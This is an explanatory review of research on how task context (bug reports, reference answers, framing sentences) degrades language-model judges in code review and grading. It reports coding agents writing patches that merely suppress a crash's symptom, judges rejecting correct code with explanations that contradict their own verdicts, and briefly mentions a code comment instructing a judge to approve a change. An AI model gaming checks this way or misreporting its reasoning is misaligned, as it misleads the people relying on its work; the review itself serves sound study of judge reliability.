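# Why more task context can make a language model's judgements worse

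## Two questions that are easy to confuse: does the change fit the description, and is the code correct?

A judge model is a large language model (LLM) used to evaluate a piece of work, such as a program, an exam answer or another model's reply. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of it in software engineering and describes the judge as a function. The function takes the item to judge, the criteria (such as correctness or readability), the type of evaluation (scoring one candidate, comparing two or ranking several) and, optionally, a reference such as a known good solution. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with an explanation.

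Judge models now have several uses. In code review, a judge reads a developer's proposed change, called a pull request, before anyone merges it. In grading, a judge decides whether an answer or a program counts as a success. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes software teams that use such grades to decide whether to ship a new version of an AI agent. A judge can also choose among several attempts at a problem. In one case that He and colleagues report, a judge picked the best of ten code samples for each problem and raised a model's success rate from 21.2% to 31.1%. Judges can also filter training data. For CleanVul, a collection of security fixes, a language model picked out the code changes that concerned security.

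The main reason for this is the volume of code. Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, and good tests take a lot of human work to write. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from 806 open-source projects, in which lines added rose by 281% in the first month after they adopted an AI coding agent. It also cites data from more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

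People usually give the judge context, meaning everything in the prompt apart from the work and the question. A typical example is the review prompt in *Sphinx* (2026), a benchmark for AI code review, which includes the pull request's title and description and the full original text of the files it changes. Human reviewers want the same things. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) studied 80,000 pull requests and found that developers value a statement of purpose and an explanation of the code, because these preserve the reasons for a change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that reviewers often cannot spot subtle logical errors without a deep understanding of the surrounding program.

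Giving a judge more of this material does not always improve its judgements, though it is reasonable to expect that it would. In an earlier version of their survey, He and colleagues noted a finding that a reference solution does not generally improve a model's evaluation of code. One possible reason is that a description or a reference adds a second question to the prompt. The person running the review wants to know about correctness, which is whether the code does what it should on all inputs that matter, including behaviour the description never mentions. The text beside the code also raises the question of conformance, which is whether the code fits that text.

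### A page count that fits the bug report and is still wrong

A website splits a long list into pages. A function computes the number of pages as `total // size`, where `//` divides and drops the remainder. A user files a bug report saying that with 101 items at 10 per page, the site shows 10 pages instead of 11. A developer changes the line to `total // size + 1`.

For 101 items the new line gives 10 + 1 = 11, the number the user asked for. For 100 items it also gives 11 instead of 10, so a visitor who clicks through to the last page finds it empty. The old line handled 100 items correctly, so the change introduced this fault.

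Let `total` be *q* × `size` + *r*, with *r* between 0 and `size` − 1. The list needs *q* pages when *r* is 0 and *q* + 1 pages otherwise. The old line always gives *q*, and the new line always gives *q* + 1. The correct form is `(total + size - 1) // size`, because adding `size - 1` before dividing raises the quotient by 1 only when *r* is not 0. At 10 items per page, the old line was wrong for nine totals in ten and the new line is wrong for one in ten. The change is an improvement, so a reviewer could easily approve it.

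A reviewer can check whether the change fits the description using only the one input in the bug report, but checking whether the code is correct requires thinking of 100, a number the report doesn't mention.

The mismatch can also run the other way. Suppose the user had ended the bug report with a proposed remedy: "just add one to the result of the division". A careful developer ignores that advice and writes the correct form. The change now departs from the bug report, and the code is right. With a fourth change that fails on both counts, the possibilities are these:

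| Bug report | Change | Pages for 101 items | Pages for 100 items | Fits the report? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 11 pages for 101 items | `(total + size - 1) // size` | 11 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Expects 11 pages for 101 items | `total // size + 1` | 11 | 11 | Yes | **No** |
| Expects 11 pages, and proposes adding one to the result | `(total + size - 1) // size` | 11 | 10 | No, it departs from the proposed remedy | **Yes** |
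| Expects 11 pages for 101 items | `round(total / size)` | 10 | 10 | No | No |

The two questions have different answers only in the middle two rows. A judge that checked only fit would pass `total // size + 1`, a missed fault, and would flag the correct formula whenever the user had proposed something else, a false alarm. In the top and bottom rows, the same judge would give the right verdict without checking correctness. A test set with only those two kinds of case would not reveal the problem, so the check described under remedies uses all four kinds of case.

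Some people who design reviews already separate the two questions. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* treats finding defects and checking that a pull request meets its issue (the bug report or feature request behind it) as separate difficulties for a human reviewer. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair faulty machine-learning code, a judge decides separately whether each repair addresses the known bug and whether it is valid, meaning that it doesn't sidestep the faulty logic or replace it with a new defect.

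One objection to drawing the line this sharply is that code is correct only relative to some purpose, and the description is often the best statement of that purpose. He and colleagues define functional correctness as producing the expected output "according to the task description". This causes no trouble in the page-count example, because nobody wants an empty last page, whether or not the description says so. Real software is less clear-cut. Shen and colleagues gave Claude models 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework, and counted 55 of them as wrong, nearly all because they failed a strengthened set of tests. A language model then compared each wrong change with the original issue. It judged that the issue required the tested behaviour in 6 cases, did not require it in 32 and was unclear in 14; the remaining 3 had no failing test to assess. Shen and colleagues accept that some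 of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may have been correct approvals. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as "all inputs that matter" in the definition of correctness, and any experiment on this subject depends on how its designers settled that question.

### Attribute substitution

The idea that a judge might answer the neighbouring question comes from the psychology of human judgement. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. In what they called attribute substitution, someone sets out to assess one property of a thing (the target attribute) but reports another that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute), usually without noticing.

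A survey of college students published in 1988 by the psychologist Fritz Strack and colleagues illustrates how people can confuse two questions. The students rated how happy they were with life in general and said how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, with a correlation of 0.12, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. The dating question had brought the students' romantic lives to mind, and many of them seem to have rated those instead of their lives in general.

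In the analogy to code review, correctness is the target attribute and fit with the description is the heuristic attribute. The analogy is appealing because fit is easier to check. The reviewer has both the description and the code, but usually not the input that breaks it.

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, applied the idea to language models. They started with simple requests that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, always got right, such as a function that sums its inputs. They then asked for the function to have a misleading name, such as `product_plus_2`. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 4.4% and 4.6%, depending on where the name appeared. In 52% to 80% of cases, Codex wrote the function that the name described. However, this result concerns an old model that was writing code, which is a different task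 from judging it.

The analogy also does not establish the cause. In people, psychologists explain substitution by quick, intuitive thinking that slower reasoning fails to correct. The Codex result does not show that a language model has both kinds of thinking, or that one question is "easier" for it in the way it is for a person. Jones and Steinhardt used human biases as a source of hypotheses and made no claim about the mechanism. They also offered a more ordinary explanation, that programs in the public code Codex learned from may match their function names more often than their written descriptions. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) points out that a model can produce human-like answers by quite different means, and cites survey research in which models did not share human response biases. For a judge model, "question substitution" should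 therefore mean a pattern in its verdicts, which follow the answer to a nearby question when that answer differs from the right one.

### Three ways context can lower accuracy

Added text can make a judge worse through question substitution, where it checks whether the change fits the description instead of whether the code is correct. For example, when the prompt includes the bug report about 101 items, the judge confirms that the new line gives 11 and passes the change.

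Added text can also change the judge's threshold for calling code faulty without changing the question it answers. For example, if the prompt includes a note that the last three changes to this function broke the website, the judge may become stricter about every change and flag the correct formula along with the faulty one. A note that a senior engineer has already tested the code might make it more lenient.

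*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured a shift of this kind. Five judge models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, and they could always see the evidence needed to catch every planted error. The researchers varied an accompanying account of how carefully an assistant had supposedly checked the recommendation. The judges caught nearly all the errors even when the account sounded thorough, although the researchers had considered that it might make them less vigilant. But as the account grew more detailed, the judges wrongly rejected more of the good recommendations, and the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of them to 96%. The effect was concentrated in the three models with openly available weights, while the two Anthropic models changed little.

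The remaining possibility is that irrelevant text distracts the judge. If the prompt includes several hundred lines of unrelated logging code, the judge might never try 100 items. Jones and Steinhardt produced an extreme version of this in Codex by placing an irrelevant function before the real task. When that function ended in `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, the share of problems Codex solved fell from 32.9% to 3.0%, and `pass` appeared in 92.7% of its answers.

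A single prompt can cause more than one of these effects, but they are worth separating because they need different fixes. If a model is judging whether a change fits a relevant bug report instead of whether the code is correct, neither deleting irrelevant files nor telling it to be stricter will correct that mistake.

### Recall, false positive rate and discrimination

Overall accuracy cannot separate these effects, so researchers count the two kinds of error apart. Recall is the share of faulty items that the judge flags as faulty. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Discrimination is how well the judge separates the two groups:

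discrimination = recall − false positive rate

Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it to choose judges because, unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the proportion of faulty items in the test set. In one of the paper's examples, only 8.3% of the items were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and had an accuracy of 85%. Another caught 57% but had an accuracy of 90%, mostly because it wrongly flagged fewer of the many harmless items. The first judge had the higher J, at 0.61 compared with 0.49.

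Suppose now that a judge reads 100 code changes, 50 faulty and 50 sound, under three different prompts. The numbers are invented:

| Prompt | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code change alone | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70% | 20% | 0.50 |
| With a warning about past failures | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 90% | 40% | 0.50 |
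| With a bug description | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 40% | 30% | 0.10 |

The warning makes the judge flag more changes, both good and bad, but it doesn't make the judge any better at telling them apart. Counting only the faults it catches would therefore make the judge look much better. With the bug description, the judge misses more faults and raises more false alarms, so it becomes much worse at telling good changes from bad.

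Question substitution would produce that last row, but distraction could too. Telling them apart requires sorting the errors by whether the change fits the description. Under substitution, missed faults should be concentrated in changes that match the description, like `total // size + 1`, and false alarms in correct changes that depart from it. Distraction gives no reason to expect this pattern.

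Real judges show the second pattern too. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged 12 of the 55 wrong changes at its lowest effort setting and 20 at the middle setting, counting the few unreadable verdicts as flags. Recall rose from 22% to 36%, but flags on the 35 correct changes also rose from 2 to 7, so discrimination stayed at 0.16. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, flagged 30 of the wrong changes and only 2 of the correct ones, for a discrimination of 0.49. Li found a similar tilt towards acceptance in three other judges that saw an issue and a change. For a typical coding agent, they accepted between 40% and 66% of the changes that had failed their tests. These results measure how often judges miss faults, but neither study ran the same reviews without the issue text, so we can't tell whether the description caused the misses.

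Researchers label a judge's errors differently. Li counts acceptance as the positive outcome, so a "false positive" in that study is a missed fault in the terms used here. A shift in willingness can also change discrimination. If a judge already catches nearly every error, as in the restaurant experiment, becoming stricter can add little recall, and the extra false alarms alone lower discrimination. Studies therefore need to report both recall and the false-alarm rate, along with the difference between them.

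Even good figures of this kind do not show what a judge is responding to. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the property being judged unchanged, and should change after a small edit that alters that property. For the page count, rewriting the correct formula as `-(-total // size)`, which gives the same result for every total, should not affect the verdict. Replacing it with `total // size + 1` should change the verdict, even though both versions satisfy the user who reported the bug.

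### Three neighbouring failures

A judge can answer whether a change fits the bug report instead of whether the code is correct, even when the report contains no opinion about the change. This differs from sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with a view that someone has stated. It also differs from obeying an instruction hidden in the input, such as a code comment telling the judge to approve the change, because an ordinary bug description contains no such command. Reciting the answer to a familiar puzzle is different too, because the model draws on its training rather than on the prompt. Codex seems to have done this when Jones and Steinhardt asked it to square a sum and it summed the squares, which is probably the more common request.

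## Experiments that ask a model to judge work against a written description or reference

To test directly whether a bug description misleads a judge, researchers could show the judge the same code changes with and without the description, then score both sets of verdicts for correctness. Some of the changes would have to fit the description but be wrong, like `total // size + 1`. I know of no clean version of this experiment, although one may exist.

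In *Automatic Patch Correctness Assessment with Large Language Model*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked Starcoder-7B, a small open model for code, whether patches from 22 automatic repair tools were "wrong" or "correct". Every patch had already passed the available tests, and people had checked which ones were correct. The model averaged 75.4% accuracy when it saw only the patch, and 75.7% when the prompt also contained the bug description and a trace of the failing run.

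This tiny difference is weak evidence about descriptions, because the model could hardly judge the patches at all. Most of them were faulty, and calling every patch wrong would have given an average accuracy of about 76%. Zhou and colleagues also report how often the model rated a faulty patch as more likely to be wrong than a sound one, a measure called AUC, on which guessing scores 50%. The model scored 41.8% without the extra material and 45.8% with it. The bug description in their example prompt also gives a judge almost nothing to match the patch against. It is a single error message from a test that expected 09 and got −2.

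Adding up to ten similar patches, each labelled right or wrong, to the prompt did help, raising accuracy to 84.0% and AUC to 77.2%.

Two other projects touch on the question. SWE-PRBench varies how much context a reviewing model gets, and RETRACE withholds the issue text. The rest of the evidence is indirect. Some experiments always supply a written requirement, so they measure how well models judge whether work fits the requirement, but not how models judge without one. A classifier trained to match patches to bug reports gives an idea of how well a patch's fit to the report predicts whether it is correct. Reviews of patches that fix a reported symptom show how often such patches are still unsound.

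### Models that reject code meeting its requirement

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models more than 700 short Python tasks with correct solutions and asked whether each solution met its written requirement, so the right answer was always yes. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of programming exercises, and from QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms. When asked for only a yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval solutions, Gemini 2.0 Flash 40.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.0%.

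Asking for more output made this worse. GPT-4o rejected 78.0% of the same solutions when it was also asked for an explanation, and 89.0% when it was asked for both an explanation and a corrected version of any code that failed. The rates for Gemini and Claude changed less, to 47.0% and 33.0% with the longest prompt. On MBPP, however, asking Claude for an explanation lowered its rejection rate from 43.1% to 33.9%.

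When a test contains only correct code, a model that rejects more of it could be a worse judge or just a stricter one, which might also catch more bugs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, therefore paired each correct solution with a buggy one, making more than 1,400 programs, and tested five models. The table gives the HumanEval results for the shortest prompt (verdict only) and the longest (verdict, explanation and fix). Jin and Chen count acceptance as the positive outcome, so the table shows their error rates converted to recall and false positive rate as defined earlier.

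| Model | Recall, verdict only | False positive rate, verdict only | Discrimination | Recall, longest prompt | False positive rate, longest prompt | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 26.2% | 0.71 | 100% | 73.2% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% | 26.2% | 0.71 | 99.4% | 36.0% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% | 25.6% | 0.66 | 94.5% | 34.1% | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% | 35.9% | 0.57 | 95.1% | 48.8% | 0.46 |
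| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 57.3% | 0.26 | 93.9% | 84.1% | 0.10 |

All five models caught more bugs under the longer prompt but became worse at telling buggy programs from correct ones. As in the restaurant experiment, most of the judges had missed few errors under the short prompt, so being stricter mainly made them reject more correct programs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs under the short prompt and almost none under the long one, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

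This looks like a change in how readily the models answer "wrong". The requirement and the code were identical in every prompt, so the models had no new information that could mislead them. The longest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so apparently the request to explain and repair the code was enough to change the verdicts, before a model had done either.

The exact rates depend on the set-up. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval solutions in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 one, although both prompts asked for a yes or no on whether the code met the requirement. Comparisons between prompts within one study are more trustworthy, but the patterns they show still have exceptions. In the 2026 study, asking for an explanation without a fix made Mistral Small accept more of both the correct and the buggy HumanEval programs.

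Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave when they rejected correct code. In almost half (48.2%), the models claimed that the logic was faulty, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1% they added a demand that wasn't in the requirement, in 13.2% they claimed there was a boundary mistake, such as `<` where `<=` belonged, and in 11.7% they misread the requirement. They rarely complained about style or speed.

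These judges were finding faults that did not exist. A judge that only matched code to its description would probably make the opposite mistake, and approve faulty code that resembled what the description asked for. However, the test sets gave the judges little opportunity to make that mistake, because each buggy program breaks its own written requirement. "Does it fit?" and "is it correct?" therefore have the same answer for every program, as they do for the correct formula and for `round(total / size)` in the page-count example. The two studies show that models can be bad at judging fit, but not whether models judge fit when someone asks about correctness.

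The models' explanations do not reliably show why they rejected the code. A second model checked whether each explanation supported its verdict and found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's answers. In 93% of them, GPT-4o rejected code that it described as acceptable in its explanation. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, it described the right symptom 98.2% of the time but the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time.

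### Two remedies for excessive rejection

In the 2025 study, Jin and Chen tried two prompts that left out the request for a fix. In the first, the model had to list everything required and then check the code against each item. In the second, it had to summarise the required behaviour and the code's actual behaviour separately, then compare the two. The second prompt cut the share of correct HumanEval solutions that GPT-4o rejected from 47.6% to 14.6%, but raised Gemini's rejection rate on MBPP from 33.5% to 37.5%. These results cannot show whether either prompt improved the models' judgement, because the test contained only correct code and a model that approved everything would have scored perfectly.

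The 2026 study used a different method, which runs the code. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on further tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. The filter then acts on the results:

- If both versions pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter overturns the rejection.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix has broken working code, and the filter overturns the rejection.
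- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests alone and lets the judge try again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view.

Averaged over the five models, the false positive rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. Recall dropped slightly in most cases, for example by 1.8 percentage points for GPT-4o on HumanEval. These are large gains, but the filter has access to the tests that define the right answer. A reviewer with tests that thorough for a new code change would have much less need for a judge model.

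### When fitting the bug report is a good guide to correctness

Some researchers have deliberately used fit as a measure of correctness. In *Is this Change the Answer to that Problem?*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) treated a bug report as a question and a patch as a possible answer. They assumed that a maintainer who reads the report and then a summary of the patch can quickly see whether the patch is relevant to the problem. They acknowledged that this is only a first screening, since maintainers also consider other things, such as how risky a change is.

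QUATRAIN, Tian and colleagues' system, compares a bug report with a short description of the patch and never examines the code directly. It uses the report's title and body, and the description comes either from the developer's own note or from a model that summarises code changes. QUATRAIN converts both texts into lists of numbers, relates the words of the description to those of the report, and turns the similarity of the results into a score between 0 and 1. Tian and colleagues trained it on correct patches paired with their own bug reports, correct patches paired with reports of unrelated bugs, and patches that people had found to be incorrect.

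In one successful example, a user complained about how a Java function for reading numbers handled text beginning with two minus signs. A special check in the function returned an empty result for such text. A repair tool deleted the check, and the generated summary described the removal of an unnecessary "--" test. QUATRAIN correctly accepted the patch because the summary clearly addressed the complaint.

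On 9,135 patches for 1,301 bugs, QUATRAIN reached an AUC of 0.886. With the cut-off at 0.5, it rejected 87.0% of the incorrect patches and 26.1% of the correct ones, a discrimination of 0.61. The score was therefore related to correctness, but the fit between patch and bug report may not have been the main reason. Tian and colleagues took 1,073 correct patches that QUATRAIN had accepted and replaced each bug report with a randomly chosen one. QUATRAIN then rejected 241 of them. Tian and colleagues conclude that it had learned to relate reports to patches, which seems right, but it still accepted the other 832, even though each was now paired with a report about a different bug.

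The wording of the patch description also strongly affected QUATRAIN's judgements. It accepted 82% of the developers' correct patches when it read the developers' own descriptions, but only 45% when it read generated summaries of the same patches. QUATRAIN was also less accurate on patches from repair tools that were missing from its training data. Its accuracy on these averaged 67.6% in tests by Zhou and colleagues, below the roughly 76% that a judge would get by calling every patch incorrect.

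Even a judge that assessed fit perfectly would be a good judge of correctness only for some collections of patches. Such a judge flags every change that doesn't fit and passes every change that does, so:

discrimination = share of faulty changes that do not fit − share of sound changes that do not fit

Suppose that 5% of the sound changes depart from their bug reports. If a crude repair tool produces faulty changes that miss the reported problem 70% of the time, the judge's discrimination is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, which is respectable. If a better tool always aims at the reported problem, and only 10% of its faulty changes miss it, discrimination falls to 0.05. The judge's skill at checking fit has not changed. (These numbers are invented.)

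How well a change fits the report is therefore a good proxy for its quality when bad changes tend to be irrelevant and the report describes all the behaviour that matters. The proxy fails when the author of a change has read the report and tried to satisfy it, as coding agents do.

Li's results are consistent with this. The three judges accepted more of the failed patches as the coding agents became more capable. In a follow-up, Li tested eight configurations of OpenHands, an open coding agent, on 250 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. The rank correlation between an agent's capability and the judges' wrongful acceptances averaged 0.944, where 1 would mean the two rise in exactly the same order. The correlation between capability and discrimination averaged −0.937. A stronger agent's failed patches may be harder to catch because they fit the issue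 better, but the study was observational and Li did not measure fit. The patches might also be neater or closer to correct.

The bug report can also be wrong. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, and its checking instructions warn that a bug description "is a claim, not a finding". The description comes from the commit that made the fix, so it calls the old behaviour a defect before anyone has checked.

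Bug reports may also contain bad advice. In a case from *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the reporter speculated that the program should "clip" certain thresholds, meaning force them into a fixed range. A model followed the suggestion and produced mathematically flawed code. The model was writing a fix, not judging one, but a judge that compared its code with the report would have found a close match.

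### Patches that stop the symptom and are still unsound

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, contains clear examples of patches that remove a reported symptom but not its cause. Some agents made the program return before it reached the line that crashed. Others replaced an invalid value with a valid one, which stopped the crash but left the underlying error unreported. If the description is only that the kernel crashes on a certain input, both repairs fit it.

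Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, give an idea of how common such patches are. They used 50 bugs found by Google's sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program for errors such as reading memory before anything has been stored in it. An AI agent wrote 20 patches for each bug, and 504 of the 1,000 patches passed the test that had reproduced the bug. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then assessed those 504 using the bug's description and a rubric, a list of requirements for a valid fix that a model had drafted and engineers had revised. It declared 219 of them (43.5%) invalid.

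A model sorted the judge's reasons for rejecting the 219 patches into groups. In 60.6% of cases, the patch had broken a requirement in the rubric, often one about style, design or memory management, so some of these patches may still have fixed the bug. In another 26.6%, the patch hid the symptom or otherwise failed to deal with the cause. In 7.3% it was incomplete, and in 5.5% it introduced a new problem. The last three groups total about 86 patches, or 17% of the patches that passed the reproduction test.

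The judge also made mistakes. It rejected five patches because they supposedly would not compile, although they had already compiled and passed the test. Three engineers examined each of 115 patches and reached a consensus that 71 were invalid and 44 valid. The judge flagged 49 of the invalid patches and 3 of the valid ones, so it was too lenient overall, and the figure of 219 is probably too low by the engineers' standard.

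Those 115 patches also come close to the missing experiment with and without a description, because Shi and colleagues kept the patches fixed and changed the other material that the judge received. The bug description was always present. The counts below follow from the rates they published:

| Material given to the judge, besides the bug description | Invalid patches flagged | Valid patches flagged | Discrimination |
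|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric as a model drafted it | 52 of 71 | 15 of 44 | 0.39 |
| A known correct patch | 42 of 71 | 7 of 44 | 0.43 |
| Rubric after engineers revised it | 49 of 71 | 3 of 44 | 0.62 |

The model had the known correct patch in its context when it drafted each rubric, and some drafts required details specific to that patch. Engineers removed these details from 10 of the 50 rubrics and unnecessary demands, such as keeping changes minimal, from 31. The judge flagged a third of the valid patches when it used the unrevised drafts. This mistake is similar to flagging the correct page-count formula because the user had suggested adding one.

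In this case, though, the judge was following instructions, and the fault was in the text it had to apply. The revised rubrics also had a built-in advantage, because the engineers used them to decide which patches were valid. The judge caught three fewer bad patches with the revised rubrics.

The engineers also needed a shared rubric to judge consistently. In a preliminary study, three of them assessed 52 patches using criteria they had each written themselves. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Three new engineers who used the same revised rubrics reached 0.66. The first group had disagreed about the cause of a bug, about unnecessary changes and about requirements unrelated to behaviour. A written standard can therefore make judgements more consistent, but it does so partly by defining what counts as valid.

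Software maintainers apply an even wider standard. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's automatic grader. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. A maintainer can reject a working patch because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions, so this figure, like the 219, includes more than incorrect code. It does show that reviewers can still find much to object to in a patch that fixes the reported problem.

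### Judges that ask "is this true?" when the question is "does this match?"

Judges can also make the opposite substitution, assessing whether an answer is true when asked whether it matches a reference. This can happen when a model grades answers to factual questions, because it usually receives a reference answer to compare them with. The two judgements agree as long as the reference is right.

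Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, separated them by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon. In a "plausible swap", the new reference was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. In a "random swap", it was an answer of the same general type taken from elsewhere in the question set, in this case Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The researchers generated one candidate answer to agree with each reference and tested all four combinations:

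| Reference | Candidate's answer | Does it match? | Verdict of a judge that relies on its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Yes | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | No | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Yes | **Incorrect** |
| Lehmann | Buffon | No | **Correct** |

The instructions told the judges to grade by the reference, so the correct verdict was the one that followed the reference, even when the reference was false. A judge that relied entirely on its own knowledge would therefore get every case right with the original references and every case wrong with the swapped ones.

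The study covered thirteen judges and four question sets. Its largest effects came from random swaps in SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy with original references | Accuracy with swapped references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
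| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |

Plausible swaps did less damage. On the same questions they took GPT-4o from 99.1% to 77.1%.

A score near 50% is ambiguous, because half of the candidates match the swapped reference and a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The judges did worst when the reference and candidate were both swapped, rejecting answers that plainly matched. Some of these rejections could come from a reluctance to approve an absurd answer. But rejecting everything can't produce a score below 50%. To score 35.1%, Qwen2.5 72B must have accepted at least 29% of the original answers that contradicted the swapped reference, which shows that it was checking those answers for truth.

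Further experiments also point to the judges' own knowledge as the cause. Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and made that answer the new reference. Accuracy hardly changed, which shows that the judges could follow a replacement reference when it matched their own answer. Their accuracy fell more when the swapped-in person was famous than when the person was obscure, and more for settled facts than for facts that change quickly.

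Larger models were not reliably better, and Qwen2.5 32B was more vulnerable than the 7B version. Models trained to reason before answering did much better, as the two versions of Qwen3 30B show. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 percentage points in any of its eight comparisons. The problem may therefore be small in the strongest current judges, but cheaper models without reasoning are still attractive for grading in bulk.

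Changing the instructions only partly reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy. Under random swaps in SciQ, its accuracy fell by 48.7 points with the standard prompt and by 34.1 points with a more forceful instruction to follow the reference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points under random swaps, but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 points under plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues suggest that when the reference is absurd, writing out the reasoning gives the model more opportunity to draw on its prior knowledge.

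Some people would prefer a judge that overrides a false reference, especially if references go out of date or contain errors. Whether overriding is a fault depends on what the grades are for. But a developer who reads "incorrect" needs to know whether the answer was false or only different from the reference. If the judge switches between these two criteria without notice, its verdicts are hard to use as a measure of either.

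## Experiments that keep the work fixed and change only what is said about it

Suppose a language model judges the same code change twice, once with a note that a senior engineer wrote it and once with a note that a trainee did. The note doesn't change whether the code is correct, so a model that assessed only correctness would give the same verdict both times, apart from the small variation that models show when they repeat a task. If the verdicts differ systematically over hundreds of changes, the note must be the cause, because nothing else differed.

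This design can detect an influence even where people would disagree about the right verdict. To tell whether the influence makes the judge worse or only stricter, researchers also need to know which items are faulty. They need to change one thing at a time, which some of the experiments below did not quite do.

### Authors, task wordings and earlier verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code contained security vulnerabilities. Their main test set, from PrimeVul, pairs 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions with 435 benign counterparts. They also used 970 Python and 1,242 Java snippets from CleanVul. The CleanVul snippets are all vulnerable, so they can show changes in recall but not in false alarms.

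The code stayed the same while the sentence introducing it changed. Each kind of sentence had a reassuring and an alarming version:

| What varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's standing in security | A principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer |
| Author's standing in other work | A long-time contributor known for efficient code | A first-time contributor with a rejected, inefficient contribution |
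| Stakes | Recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly | Missing a vulnerability can lead to a security breach |
| Task | The model must "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" | The model must "identify potential violations" of the same guidelines |
| Explicit earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked the code VULNERABLE |
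| Implied earlier verdict | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass its security checks |

Shahriar and colleagues use "halo effect" for the effect of the author's reputation, "framing" for the effect of how the stakes and task are worded, and "anchoring" for the effect of an earlier verdict. To measure a model's susceptibility to each, they divided the absolute difference in recall between the alarming and reassuring versions by the model's recall under a neutral prompt, then averaged over the wordings and languages. Across the eight models, susceptibility averaged 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect.

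Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 75.5% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when the prompt said "verify" and 92.4% when it said "identify". Dividing that gap of 16.9 points by the model's neutral recall of 73.1% gives a susceptibility of 23%. This division makes small shifts look large in models with low neutral recall. A gap of 22 points counts as 67% for DeepSeek V3.1, whose neutral recall was 32.6%, but would count as only 24% for LLaMA 4, whose neutral recall was 91.3%. The measure also leaves out false alarms, so high susceptibility does not by itself mean worse judgement.

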